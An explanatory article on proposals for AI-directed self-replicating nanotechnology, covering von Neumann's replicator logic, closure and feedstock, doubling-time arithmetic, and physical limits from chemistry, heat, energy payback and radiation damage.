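# Self-replicating nanotechnology directed by AI, and whether it could rebuild cities and economies

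## What is being proposed, and the ideas behind it

Self-replicating nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which machines built on the scale of molecules would copy themselves from supplied materials, energy and instructions. The prefix "nano" refers to the nanometre, which is a billionth of a metre, or a few atoms across. The machines would then build larger things, starting with materials and devices and eventually including housing, water mains, power stations and the equipment of a whole economy. In the versions people discuss today, AI systems would design the machines, run the factories and coordinate the work.

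As of December 2026, nobody has built an artificial machine of this size that both copies itself and builds useful products. Moriarty et al. (2026), physicists who move single atoms with microscope tips, still treat even a molecular factory as an open and ambitious question in their review, *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*. The case for and against the proposal therefore rests on indirect evidence: calculations from physics, paper designs, laboratory experiments, living cells, larger machines and models of economic growth.

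### Four things under one name

A good deal of the confusion around the subject comes from using the word "nanotechnology" for four different things.

The nanotechnology already on sale consists of materials and chips, such as fine particles, thin coatings and transistors with features a few nanometres across, none of which can build anything. *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* credits the word "nanotechnology" to the Japanese scientist Norio Taniguchi, who used it in 1974 for processing materials "by one atom or one molecule". Chip factories are not yet that precise. In *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), John Randall of Zyvex Labs describes their methods as largely analog, meaning that they produce features close to a target size, whereas a digital method would place an exact number of atoms.

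Molecular machines are a separate achievement, and they already exist. *Photochemical Energy Conversion with Artificial Molecular Machines* (2021) defines one as an assembly of a discrete number of molecular components that makes controlled mechanical movements in response to an outside stimulus. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing and making them. Chemists now have molecular hinges, rotors and switches. Some of these machines assist chemical reactions, though *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) described that work as being at the proof-of-concept stage. An assembler is a more demanding device that guides chemical reactions by holding the reacting molecules in position with atomic precision. Chemists call this way of making or breaking bonds mechanosynthesis.

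A nanofactory would combine a great many molecular machines in a fixed installation, perhaps the size of a desktop printer. It would turn feedstock, or prepared raw material, into finished goods. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2006) wrote that a ten-kilogram nanofactory could produce ten kilograms of products "in hours or less". That figure comes from design calculations, because no nanofactory exists. The general term for making large products by guiding molecules to chosen positions is molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing.

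Finally there are self-replicating machines, which make working copies of themselves. They need not be small at all.

Achieving any one of these does not achieve the next. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, points out that a molecular motor is not necessarily an assembler, and that a factory need not reproduce itself, just as a semiconductor plant does not make semiconductor plants. But the distinction between a nanofactory and a self-replicating machine is less sharp than that comparison suggests. *From Feynman to Nanofactories*, published by Foresight, an institute that Drexler co-founded and later left, lists another nanofactory among the things a nanofactory could make. If so, an owner could order copies, and the number of factories would multiply even though no molecular machine inside them could reproduce. Such factories would affect economic growth in much the same way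 as self-replicating machines, but they would be much safer, because a desktop factory that depends on a plug and a feedstock canister cannot spread and reproduce on its own.

### From Feynman to Engines of Creation

Histories of the field usually begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In the published version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) started from the mechanical hands that nuclear workers use to handle radioactive material from a distance. He suggested building a set of these hands at one-quarter scale, then using them to make quarter-size tools and another set of hands at one-sixteenth scale. Making ten sets at each step, all wired to the same levers, would multiply the number of hands as they got smaller. Feynman wanted "a billion tiny factories", all drilling and stamping at once. A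 billion lathes at 1/4000 scale would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe.

Feynman's scheme is mass production without self-replication, since each set of hands makes smaller hands and never a copy of itself. He also asked what people could do if they could arrange atoms one by one, within the limits of chemical stability, and said that no law of physics seemed to forbid doing so. Small machines could also be copied more exactly, because two large machines are never exactly the same size, while a machine 100 atoms high only has to be accurate to half a percent to match another's size exactly.

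The talk's influence is uncertain. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, counts five places where Feynman admits he doesn't know how to do what he describes, and quotes an audience member who recalled that most people took the talk for a joke. Toumey asks whether it guided the later inventors of atom-moving microscopes or whether writers credited it with that influence afterward.

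Drexler turned the idea into a programme, starting with a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He argued that chemists who learned to design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery, which could then position reactive groups of atoms precisely. He started from biology, where proteins already do this kind of work. *Engines of Creation*, his popular 1986 book, described "replicating assemblers" that would build things, including copies of themselves, and discussed how the resulting abundance might affect medicine, spaceflight, war and the economy.

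Drexler then dropped self-replication from the design. In the 2006 edition, Drexler recalls that further study had shown tiny self-copying machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed desktop-scale factories instead. By then the earlier idea had spread to films and novels as swarms of "nanobots" that replicate out of control and eat the world. A long dispute over assemblers followed, with the chemist Richard Smalley as the best-known critic. Meanwhile, "nanotechnology" came to refer to the particles and coatings that governments were funding. Drexler took part in the dispute and gives a one-sided account of it, but the change of design is a matter of record. People who argue about self-replicating nanomachines today are often arguing about a proposal that its originator gave up more than thirty years ago.

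### How a machine could copy itself

The logic of self-replication predates these proposals and does not depend on size. The mathematician John von Neumann worked it out in lectures in 1948 and 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited and completed.

There are two apparent reasons why machines could not copy themselves. First, a machine that makes another seems to need a full description of the product and rules for building it, so it would have to be more complicated than the product, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. Each generation would then be simpler than the last. Second, if a machine must contain a complete description of itself, that description must include a description of the description, and so on without end.

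Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. A 1948 version used eight kinds of parts, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, organs that weld or cut a joint, and a few switching elements. Three devices can be built from these parts. The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and assembles that machine, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, duplicates a description. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off in the right order. The description, written φ, is a chain of girders with side pieces attached or missing to represent ones and zeros.

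1. The machine begins as A + B + C, with its own description φ(A + B + C) attached.
2. C switches on B, which turns the one description into three.
3. C switches on A, which consumes one of the three and builds a new A + B + C from the surrounding parts.
4. C fastens a second description to the new machine and cuts the pair loose. The third stays with the parent.

The result is two complete machines where there was one. Von Neumann's version made only two copies of the description, which left the parent without one. Burks pointed out that a third copy fixes this. With two copies, each parent can reproduce only once, so the number of machines able to reproduce never rises above one.

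The design works because it uses the description twice, once as instructions that A carries out and once as marks that B copies regardless of their meaning. Since B gives the new machine its description, φ has to describe only A, B and C, not itself, which avoids an endless regress. The definition is not circular either, because A and B are specified in full, and C is specified for any machine, before they are given a description of themselves.

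*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains why self-replication needs both a constructor and a copier. A constructor that has its own description builds a second constructor, but the second one has no description, so replication stops there. A copier can duplicate a description indefinitely without ever producing a machine that could read it.

The scheme becomes interesting for industry if the description also includes any further device D, such as a solar panel or a brick, because the machine then makes a D each time it copies itself. A random change in the part of the description that covers D passes to all later generations, while a change affecting A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce. Von Neumann saw this as a primitive form of mutation.

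Biologists later found the same arrangement in cells. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the fullest survey of the subject, Freitas and Merkle (2004) match the constructor to the ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines), the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, the controller to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the description to the DNA. They add that the match is incomplete, but it still shows that the scheme is physically possible, at least in warm water and with parts made of protein.

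Von Neumann proved that self-replication involves no logical contradiction and that complexity need not decline from one generation to the next. He acknowledged in the lectures that assuming ready-made parts throws "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. The first design also left out fuel and energy. A later version, in which the machine is a pattern on an endless grid of squares, each with 29 possible states, made the argument rigorous but removed physics altogether. Freitas and Merkle note that nobody built the physical version or even designed it in full, and they report an estimate that it might have hundreds of thousands or millions of parts. A practical replicator would need to do less than von Neumann's A, a universal constructor able to build any machine from the given parts. It would have to build only its own components and its intended products.

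### Closure and feedstock

A real replicating system cannot assume a supply of ready-made parts. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that such a system supplies for itself. Freitas and Merkle's test for parts is whether a factory could make every piece it is built from. If it could not make some of them, closure is partial, and copying stops as soon as someone outside stops sending the missing items.

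Those items are called "vitamin parts". Early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that systems could reach 90 to 96 percent closure in particular applications, with the rest shipped from Earth. The vitamins tend to be parts such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light to carry and very hard to make. It takes several tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips, a ratio of roughly 35,000 to one. A 1980 NASA study of self-copying lunar factories distinguished three requirements: the factory must be able to make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. Filling one gap means adding a machine, whose own parts the factory must then also be able to make.

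Molecular machinery is attractive because it might shorten this list. Freitas and Merkle use the example of a manipulator arm that Drexler designed on paper, which has about four million atoms but only about fifty parts. An arm making its own parts would weigh about fifty times as much as each part, whereas the chip factory weighs tens of thousands of times as much as its chips. This is a good argument for the arm, but it is less relevant to the factory's pumps, sorting equipment, power supply and computers, and closure depends on the whole factory.

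Full closure is clearly possible on some scale. Together, the factories of the United States make all the equipment used in factories, so as a group they reproduce themselves, with millions of people working in them. Freitas and Merkle count such a system as self-replicating whoever controls it. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves open how small the system can be and whether it can work without people. A fully closed system also still needs ore, sunlight and air from outside.

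Claims about self-replication are easiest to exaggerate in what they assume about feedstock, the parts and materials a machine builds with. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too large and capable defines the problem away. A robot that joins two finished half-robots makes a copy of itself, but most of the manufacturing happened elsewhere. Similarly, a molecular machine that builds with purified, reactive molecules needs a chemical industry to supply them. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that sensibly designed replicators would require specially prepared materials, which would make them harmless outside the factory.

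### What AI is supposed to contribute

Closure requires information as well as matter and energy. Something has to design the machines, run them and decide what they build. People do this in existing factories, but in the proposal AI would do it, in three roles.

The first is design. Foresight expects that product design may become the largest cost once materials and energy are cheap, and hopes for engineering software that works thousands of times faster than human teams. Drexler (2024) argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the route laid out in 1981 was stuck for forty years because proteins were so hard to design, and that machine-learning tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, have removed this obstacle. He concedes that the chain of developments still to come "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials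 and devices.

A molecular factory would also need a control system that can detect and correct its mistakes. Moriarty et al. point out that atomically precise manufacturing would take far more than a method for moving atoms. It would need a structure of automated decisions, from recognising what the microscope image shows to choosing the next move. Learning systems have begun to handle parts of this, such as shifting individual silver atoms across a surface, but this work uses single tips to move single atoms and is still very far from a factory.

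Once there are many machines, coordinating them becomes the problem. Feynman's billion lathes would all have made the same motion at the same moment, which works for identical parts such as washers, but a city needs different things built in different places in a certain order. Sending separate commands to trillions of machines looks impractical, so proposals usually assume distributed control, in which each machine acts on local information and no central computer directs every move.

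Nobody knows how much time AI would save in developing nanotechnology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* asks how much sooner it would arrive with a large workforce of AIs that were as able as people, or a hundred times faster. The paper can name only one public study that does this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, and that study concerns solar power. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* defines an industrial explosion as accelerating growth of physical production once automated factories can build more automated factories. It places nanotechnology last of three stages, after AI-directed human workers and then fully automated robot factories, so a great deal of growth would come before the first nanofactory. Drexler now takes a related view, that advances in robotics and automated production would have broadly similar effects to nanotechnology,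 which he considers secondary.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The hope of rebuilding cities with tiny machines rests on one formula. If a population of machines starts at N0 and doubles every T hours, weeks or years, then after a time t it has grown to

N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

One kilogram of self-replicating machines would have to double about 36.5 times (the base-2 logarithm of 10^11) to reach 100 million tonnes, or 10^11 kilograms. That would take about a day and a half with a doubling time of one hour, 37 weeks with a doubling time of one week, and 37 years with a doubling time of one year.

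One of Drexler's ten-kilogram nanofactories, producing ten kilograms an hour, would need over a million years to reach the target if it never built another factory.

The total time depends almost entirely on the doubling time, T, and very little on the starting stock. A single machine of four million carbon atoms, the size of Drexler's arm, would weigh about 8 × 10^-20 kilograms and would need about 63 extra doublings to reach one kilogram. If each doubling took an hour, these would add less than three days.

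The formula also assumes that T stays constant, which is its weakest point. Half of the final mass appears in the last doubling. With a one-hour doubling time, the machines would have to take in 50 million tonnes of feedstock in the final hour, or about 14,000 tonnes a second, along with the energy to process it. Partial closure also limits growth. A system that makes 96 percent of its own mass would need four million tonnes of vitamin parts by the end, and could grow no faster than someone delivered them.

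Advocates have mostly assumed short doubling times. Foresight speaks of doubling the stock of capital in "mere days or less". Freitas and Merkle calculate that Drexler's arm, placing a million atoms a second, would handle its own mass in about four seconds, although handling that much material is not the same as making a working copy. No experiment supports either figure. The rest of the subject depends on whether the realistic doubling time is closer to an hour, a week or a year, and physics sets the first limits on it.

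## Physical limits on how fast machines can copy themselves

A machine that copies itself has to move material into place, make chemical bonds, get rid of heat and collect enough energy to do it all again. Physicists and engineers have estimated how long each of these must take. Their answers range from seconds to many years, mostly because they assume different materials and energy sources.

### Size and speed

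The argument for very short doubling times starts from the short distances that small parts have to travel. Drexler's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* gives a scaling law under which mechanical parts naturally move at about the same speed whatever their size. A part a millionth as long therefore completes its movement in about a millionth of the time. At one metre per second, a part crosses a metre in a second and a nanometre in a nanosecond.

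The speed stays constant because the strength of materials limits how fast a part can accelerate. Teaching notes from Union College on the scaling rules in Drexler's *Nanosystems* list the force a part can bear as growing with the square of its length, L, since a thicker part can bear more. Mass grows with the cube of L. The greatest acceleration a part can stand is force divided by mass, so it is proportional to 1/L, and small parts can start and stop much more sharply. The time a part needs to cross its own length from rest is proportional to the square root of (L divided by the acceleration), and so to L, which means that distance and time shrink in the same proportion and the speed does not change.

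Suppose a machine handles pieces that are always the same fraction of its own mass. Halving its length doubles the number of pieces it handles per second, so it handles its own mass in half the time. A robot arm that takes 1,000 seconds to handle its own weight in parts would take a thousandth of a second if it were one-millionth as long. On this basis, Drexler estimates that nanoscale machinery could produce about a million times as much per kilogram of machine as conventional machinery.

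This scaling breaks down for molecular machines because atoms do not shrink with the machine. A factory robot can fit a car door in one movement, but a molecular arm that builds from single atoms needs a separate movement for each atom. Drexler's arm would therefore need as long as four seconds to handle its own mass.

Small machines lose most of their millionfold advantage in output per kilogram when they are part of a system that builds large products. A nanofactory would work by convergent assembly, in which the smallest machines make tiny blocks and successively larger machines join them into bigger blocks until the product is finished. The last machines would handle pieces as large as those in an ordinary factory and move them no faster. Drexler concludes that a complete system would produce about as much per kilogram as final assembly does in conventional manufacturing. That would still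 be a large improvement, because final assembly is only the last step in a chain that now begins at a mine.

Freitas and Merkle compared replication time with mass for 126 biological species and nine artificial replicators, most of them designs on paper. With t in seconds and M in kilograms, their trend line is

t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

This formula gives 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10^-15 kilograms and about 200 days for a replicator of one kilogram. A 100-ton lunar factory designed by NASA would take a year to copy itself, and a 443-ton space probe designed by Freitas would take 54 years. Freitas and Merkle describe these times as close to the formula's line, but the formula gives ten years for the lunar factory, so "close" means within a factor of about ten.

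If a machine's replication time is proportional to its length, and its mass to its length cubed, then replication time grows as M^(1/3), where M is mass. For living things the exponent is 1/4, which biologists explain by the branching networks that carry material through an organism's body. Freitas and Merkle describe a nanofactory layout by J. Storrs Hall, built as a tree in which each unit branches into two, that would match the biological exponent. A replicator that is a trillion times heavier would take 10,000 times as long to copy itself with an exponent of 1/3, but only 1,000 times as long with an exponent of 1/4.

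The trend relating size to copying speed is a weak guide to machines nobody has built. A LEGO robot that assembles copies of itself does so much faster than its weight would suggest, because it starts from a few large parts. An assembler that Merkle and Freitas designed on paper would be at least a thousand times slower than a living thing of its size. How much manufacturing is done before the parts arrive can evidently matter more than size.

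Freitas and Merkle argue that fast replication matters commercially. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, which would take ordinary machinery 2 to 20 years, and the factory may be obsolete by the time it is finished. They say the expansion would take two and a half days with a replication time of 1,000 seconds. Twenty doublings at that rate would actually take less than six hours, so they understate their own case, but the 1,000-second figure is an assumption.

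### Chemistry and supply

A machine has to wait for chemical reactions, however quickly it moves. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) estimates the shortest possible doubling times from quantities such as the masses of the electron and the proton. The estimates are meant for bacteria, but most of the reasoning applies to any replicator that builds itself by chemical reactions in a fluid.

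They begin with a replicator that has plenty of energy and is held up only by the speed of its reactions. Molecules in a fluid meet by drifting about at random, and for two molecules of similar size the highest possible rate of meeting is

k_on = (4π/3) × (c / c_f) / (√A × τ), where τ = (ħ / k_B T) × √(m_p / m_e)

Here c is the concentration of building blocks, c_f is the concentration of the fluid's own molecules, and A is the mass of a fluid molecule in atomic units (18 for water). The time τ depends only on temperature and on constants of nature: Planck's constant ħ, Boltzmann's constant k_B, and the masses of the proton and electron. At body temperature, τ is about a trillionth of a second. Amino acids at the concentration found in cells would arrive at a given target about two billion times a second.

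Most meetings come to nothing, because the molecules must first get over an energy barrier, ΔE. The fraction that succeed falls exponentially as the barrier rises. If each self-copying unit needs N new bonds, one after another, then

k_max = k_on × e^(−ΔE / k_B T)

T_min = N / k_max

Mehta and Kondev estimate the energy barrier by treating a chemical bond as a spring that must stretch or compress by 30 to 50 percent before it reacts, which gives 0.4 to 1.1 electronvolts. They set N to 7,400, the number of bonds linking amino acids in a ribosome's proteins, because a fast-growing bacterium consists largely of ribosomes. They also assume the best case, in which every ribosome copies itself at the same time.

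The calculated minimum doubling time is about 10 seconds for an energy barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, 480 seconds for 0.5, and 10^11 seconds (about 3,000 years) for 1. The fastest known bacterium doubles in about 600 seconds. The agreement with the 0.5 estimate is encouraging, but it depends on choosing a barrier near that value. Changing the barrier by 0.1 electronvolts changes the result almost fiftyfold, which, according to the paper, makes firmer predictions difficult.

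Mechanosynthesis might beat these figures. A device that holds two molecules in contact does not have to wait for them to meet by chance, and a designer could choose very reactive building blocks with low barriers, though this shifts some of the time and energy to the feedstock plant. Large molecular machines would also take longer to copy because they have more bonds to form. The fastest known ribosomes add about 20 amino acids a second. At 20 operations a second, an arm of four million atoms that placed one atom at a time would need more than two days to build another arm. To match the four-second figure, it would have to work 50,000 times faster.

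For replicators short of energy, Mehta and Kondev divide the energy needed for a copy by the rate at which energy arrives:

T_min = (N_bond × E_bond) / (k_on × E_food)

N_bond is now the number of new bonds in the whole organism, E_bond is the energy of each bond, k_on is the rate at which food molecules reach the cell's surface, and E_food is the energy the cell gets from each molecule. Since k_on is proportional to concentration, food that is ten times scarcer makes the doubling time ten times longer. The formula gives a doubling time of 42 days for bacteria that live on traces of nitrite, and 1 to 100 years for bacteria deep in the ocean crust that live on dissolved hydrogen, which is even scarcer. Both estimates fit the observations. A machine that gathered a rare material from its surroundings, instead of drawing feedstock from a canister, would face the same kind of delay.

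The same paper estimates from physical constants that growth takes between 3 and 33 megajoules per kilogram of new dry mass, depending on how much of the building material the cell finds ready-made. Single-celled organisms use about 10 megajoules per kilogram. The formula does not include the organism's size, because the energy needed depends on the number of bonds per atom and the energy of each bond. Making a machine smaller can therefore make it faster, but it does not reduce the energy needed per kilogram.

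### Heat

Copying also gives off heat, and for some years it looked as if this might set a general speed limit. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) starts from the fact that the laws governing individual particles work equally well forwards and backwards. Any process can therefore run in reverse in principle, but the more heat it gives off, the less likely the reverse becomes. If one bacterium almost always becomes two, and two almost never turn back into one and some food, the copying must produce a good deal of entropy, mostly as heat.

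In its best-known form, England's inequality is

Δs ≥ ln(g / δ)

Here Δs is the total entropy produced in making one copy, measured in units of k_B, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which it decays. The faster a replicator copies itself and the longer it lasts, the more entropy it must produce per copy.

England tested the idea on the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The chance that a new cell spontaneously falls apart into food is too hard to calculate, so England estimated the chance of a more likely event, in which all of the cell's 1.6 billion peptide bonds (the links between amino acids) break within one 20-minute division. Each bond normally lasts about 600 years. Together with a generous allowance for other changes in entropy, this estimate gave a minimum of about 85 k_B T of heat per bond, where k_B T is the typical energy of thermal motion. The measured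 figure is 220 k_B T, less than three times the minimum. MIT News reported a ratio of about six, based on the version published in 2013.

If the inequality were a true speed limit, it would restrict durable machines more than fragile ones. England compared a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour with a hypothetical DNA version of the same reaction. The RNA must give off at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts millions of times longer, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction could not supply enough energy for the DNA to double every hour.

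Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, showed that this reading is mistaken. The derivation requires the decay rate δ to be the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the materials that made it. Kolchinsky proved that no replicator can both do this and copy itself at fixed rates per individual.

The proof is easiest to follow with a molecule X that makes copies of itself from a raw material A. X can form by copying (X + A → 2X) or spontaneously (A → X). Both reactions turn one A into one X, so thermodynamics favours each over its reverse by the same ratio. If lone X molecules turned back into A much more often than copying ran in reverse, X would also form spontaneously much more often than by copying, and it would not be a self-replicator.

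Real replicators usually decay into something other than the materials they were made from. RNA reacts with water and leaves a waste product, and bacteria die. Copying and decay are therefore separate processes, and no general law connects their rates. Kolchinsky applied England's inequality to *E. coli*, using its measured death rate of about five cells in 10,000 per generation. The inequality gave a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, but the cell produces 3.3 × 10^11, about 43 billion times as much, so the limit has no practical use.

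Kolchinsky's objection is convincing. The second law of thermodynamics still requires some dissipation, but the amount can be tiny. For simple molecular replicators in a steadily diluted solution, Kolchinsky (2021), in *A thermodynamic threshold for Darwinian evolution*, derived the inequality

σ ≥ −ln(1 − φ / f)

where σ is the free energy dissipated per copy in units of k_B T, φ is the actual growth rate and f is the highest rate the replicator could reach. The cost becomes infinite as growth approaches its maximum, but at 99 percent of the maximum it is only 4.6 units, about a quarter of what a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP.

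Heat remains an engineering problem. By England's figures, *E. coli* gives off about 5 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of dry mass it produces. If copying takes 20 minutes, that is about 4 kilowatts per kilogram, roughly the power of two electric kettles. A bacterium loses this heat easily because it is tiny and surrounded by water. A machine that gave off the same heat per kilogram but copied itself in four seconds would produce more than a megawatt per kilogram, and a solid block of such machines would destroy itself unless something carried the heat away. Freitas and Merkle think nanomachines could replicate 10 to 100 times faster than living things of the same size, but at a higher power density.

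### The energy payback rule

A firmer limit applies to any system that has to build its own power supply. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. In general, a unit of power equipment that takes E joules to build and delivers P joules a day has a payback time of τ = E / P days.

Now let N units put all of their output into making more units. Together they deliver N × P joules a day, enough for N × P / E new ones, so

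dN/dt = N / τ, and therefore N = N0 × e^(t/τ)

If machines put all the energy they collect into building copies, their number grows at a rate of 1/τ, where τ is the energy payback time, or the time a machine takes to collect as much energy as was used to build it. Actual growth must be slower because some of the energy goes to other uses. The shortest possible doubling time is τ multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69τ. This is shorter than the payback time because new machines start contributing energy before the older ones have collected as much as was used to build them. With a payback time of ten days, the number of machines could double in about seven days at best.

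A machine that plugs into an existing grid is exempt from this rule only while the grid can meet its demand, which would not be long. If the replicators that must reach 100 million tonnes double every hour and need 10 megajoules per kilogram, as bacteria do, they would draw about 140 terawatts in the last hour, nearly eight times the power that humanity uses. A one-gigawatt power station would need 32 years to supply the energy for the whole 100 million tonnes. Fast replication on the scale of cities therefore depends on how quickly the power supply can grow.

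### A solar power system designed to reproduce

Present-day solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Damon Binder, a physicist by training at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has calculated how much shorter this time could become. Binder's design assumes unlimited robot labour and decades of engineering progress, but not molecular manufacturing.

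Payback time depends on how much material a system needs and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram (its embodied energy). There is limited room to reduce embodied energy, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and decades of effort have hardly improved on that. Binder therefore concentrates on using less material.

Most of a normal solar panel's mass is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months or faster, a panel only has to last a year. Binder's version is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll over the ground and staple down. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, convert sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Averaged over day and night, a square metre would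 deliver about 40 watts. Making the film alone would take about 4 megajoules per square metre, which it would generate in little more than a day.

An economy also needs power at night and in places far from the panels. Binder adds batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and back, and a 1,000-kilometre high-voltage aluminium line. The table gives the energy needed to build each part, per watt of power delivered.

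| Part of the system | At today's energy cost per kilogram (MJ per watt) | At the thermodynamic minimum (MJ per watt) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.572 | 0.200 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 0.048 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Payback time | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

Moving the power takes more energy than collecting it. With an energy payback time of 10.4 days, the system could double in about a week if the factories that make the parts required no energy to build or run.

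They do not, and the faster the economy grows, the more they matter. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, while about 62 terajoules' worth of aluminium passes through it in a year. Over a long life its own cost is trivial. But when growth is exponential at a rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so it has made little aluminium over which to spread that cost. Adding up such costs for the 36 processes in the supply chain, Binder finds that they lengthen the payback time by 154 × g days, with g measured per day. The growth rate then has to satisfy

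g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays raise the doubling time to about 16 days, because factories take weeks to build and heat up, and a solar panel laid at sunset produces nothing until morning. Binder also tried shorter lines and versions without batteries, and allowed up to 12 days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain. The doubling times stayed between about ten days and a month.

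The doubling-time estimate is fairly robust because energy use is spread over many materials and none dominates. Even with factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time is 32 days. However, the design relies on parts that nobody has shown to last. One battery catalyst would need to run for a year but has survived only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder used the AI model Claude to size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build, so those numbers are design targets. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would also run out by the time capacity reached about 100 terawatts, a few doublings of present world power, although seawater contains more iodine and a different panel could do without caesium.

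Binder's figures cover only the power system and the factories that make it. Vehicles, robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder concedes that these could hold back the rest of the economy and are harder to work out from first principles.

### What nanotechnology could change

Binder argues that nanotechnology would not greatly shorten the doubling time of an economy that still had to store power overnight and send it across a country. The strength of a material's chemical bonds limits how much energy each kilogram can hold before it breaks, and also determines how much energy the material takes to make. A battery therefore takes more energy to build than it can store, unless its main ingredient takes almost no energy to obtain, as with iron ore. Transmission lines are also limited, because a conductor of a given resistivity must have a certain thickness to carry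 a given current without wasting too much power. Building batteries and lines atom by atom would not change these limits, so Binder expects such an economy to still take weeks to double.

A doubling time of weeks may be a slight overestimate. At the thermodynamic minimum, the system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line takes 3.4 days to generate the energy needed to build it. If molecular factories came close to that minimum and were so productive that the energy needed to build them hardly mattered, Binder's numbers would allow a doubling time of about four days, even with processing delays. No known factory comes near this, but physics does not rule it out.

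Machines that used power where they collected it, and only while the sun shone, would not need batteries or long power lines. The thickness of their solar panels would then limit how fast energy production could double, and Binder cannot rule out doubling times of several days. Algae also use energy where they collect it, and the fastest double in a couple of hours, but they supply no electricity and make nothing strong enough to support a roof.

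If building a kilogram of machinery takes 10 megajoules and each square metre of collector supplies 40 watts, machines that double every hour could weigh at most about 21 grams per square metre. That limit includes the panel, the factory and everything else they copy, and is about a fifth of the weight of Binder's plastic film. Even if the machines captured all the sunlight, the limit would be only about 100 grams. With a kilogram of equipment per square metre, which is still very little for an economy that makes bricks and pipes, the shortest doubling time at 40 watts is two days.

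Sunlight therefore supplies too little power for anything much heavier than a film to double every hour, though it could support doubling in days or weeks. This does not show that anyone can build such a machine. All these calculations also assume that every copy works as well as the machine that made it.

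## Errors, wear and the limits of self-repair

A population of machines can keep doubling only if enough of the copies work long enough to copy themselves. A copy may be faulty from the start because an atom is in the wrong place, or it may become damaged later.

### What damages a molecular machine

Heat is the most familiar cause. Atoms at room temperature vibrate about 10^13 times a second, and now and then a bond gathers enough energy to break. The rate for a single bond is roughly

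rate = 10^13 × e^(−E / k_B T) per second

where E is the energy needed to break it and k_B T, the typical energy of thermal motion, is about 0.0259 electronvolts. A carbon–carbon bond of the kind found in diamond takes about 3.6 electronvolts to break, so heat alone would break it about once in 10^47 seconds. A bond of 1.5 electronvolts would last about 50,000 years. That sounds safe, but in a machine with a billion such bonds one would break about every half hour. This is a good reason to build from diamond-like carbon, as most designs for molecular factories do.

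Stray molecules are a threat mainly during building, when unfinished surfaces and tool tips are highly reactive. Oxygen or water would bond to them, so the working space has to be free of both. An assembler that Merkle designed on paper would sit inside a neon-filled graphite envelope of 25 million atoms. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, points out that a single error in the envelope could let in contaminants that would ruin the product. Impurities could also arrive with the feedstock. Freitas and Merkle expect larger assemblers, which take in more molecules, to need several stages of sorting to keep impurities out.

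Radiation is harder to exclude. Drexler estimated the damage from heat, light and radiation in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the book that followed, *Nanosystems*. Phoenix reports his estimate as up to a 3 percent chance of damage per year for an unshielded cubic micron of small parts, a cube a thousandth of a millimetre on each side. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* also gives a figure of several percent, with background radiation as the hardest cause to reduce. Both figures are calculated rather than measured. A thin shield stops alpha particles, which destroy everything along a short track, but gamma rays, which leave scattered single defects, require much more shielding.

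If a one-micron machine has a 3 percent chance of radiation damage each year, one that copied itself in an hour would have only about a 3-in-a-million chance of being damaged during that hour, so radiation would hardly slow its copying. But a five-micron cube of machinery with no spare parts would have a 98 percent chance of failing within a year, and a solid kilogram of machinery would take about 270,000 damaging hits every second.

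A single hit matters so much because the parts are so small. A diamond shaft one nanometre wide is about six atoms across, so one atom sticking out of its surface makes a bump a sixth of the shaft's width. The parts also don't wear gradually and give warning as a steel bearing does, because the least they can lose is a whole atom. During building, each new atom has to attach to those already in place, and Phoenix expects one misplaced atom would usually make the next steps fail too.

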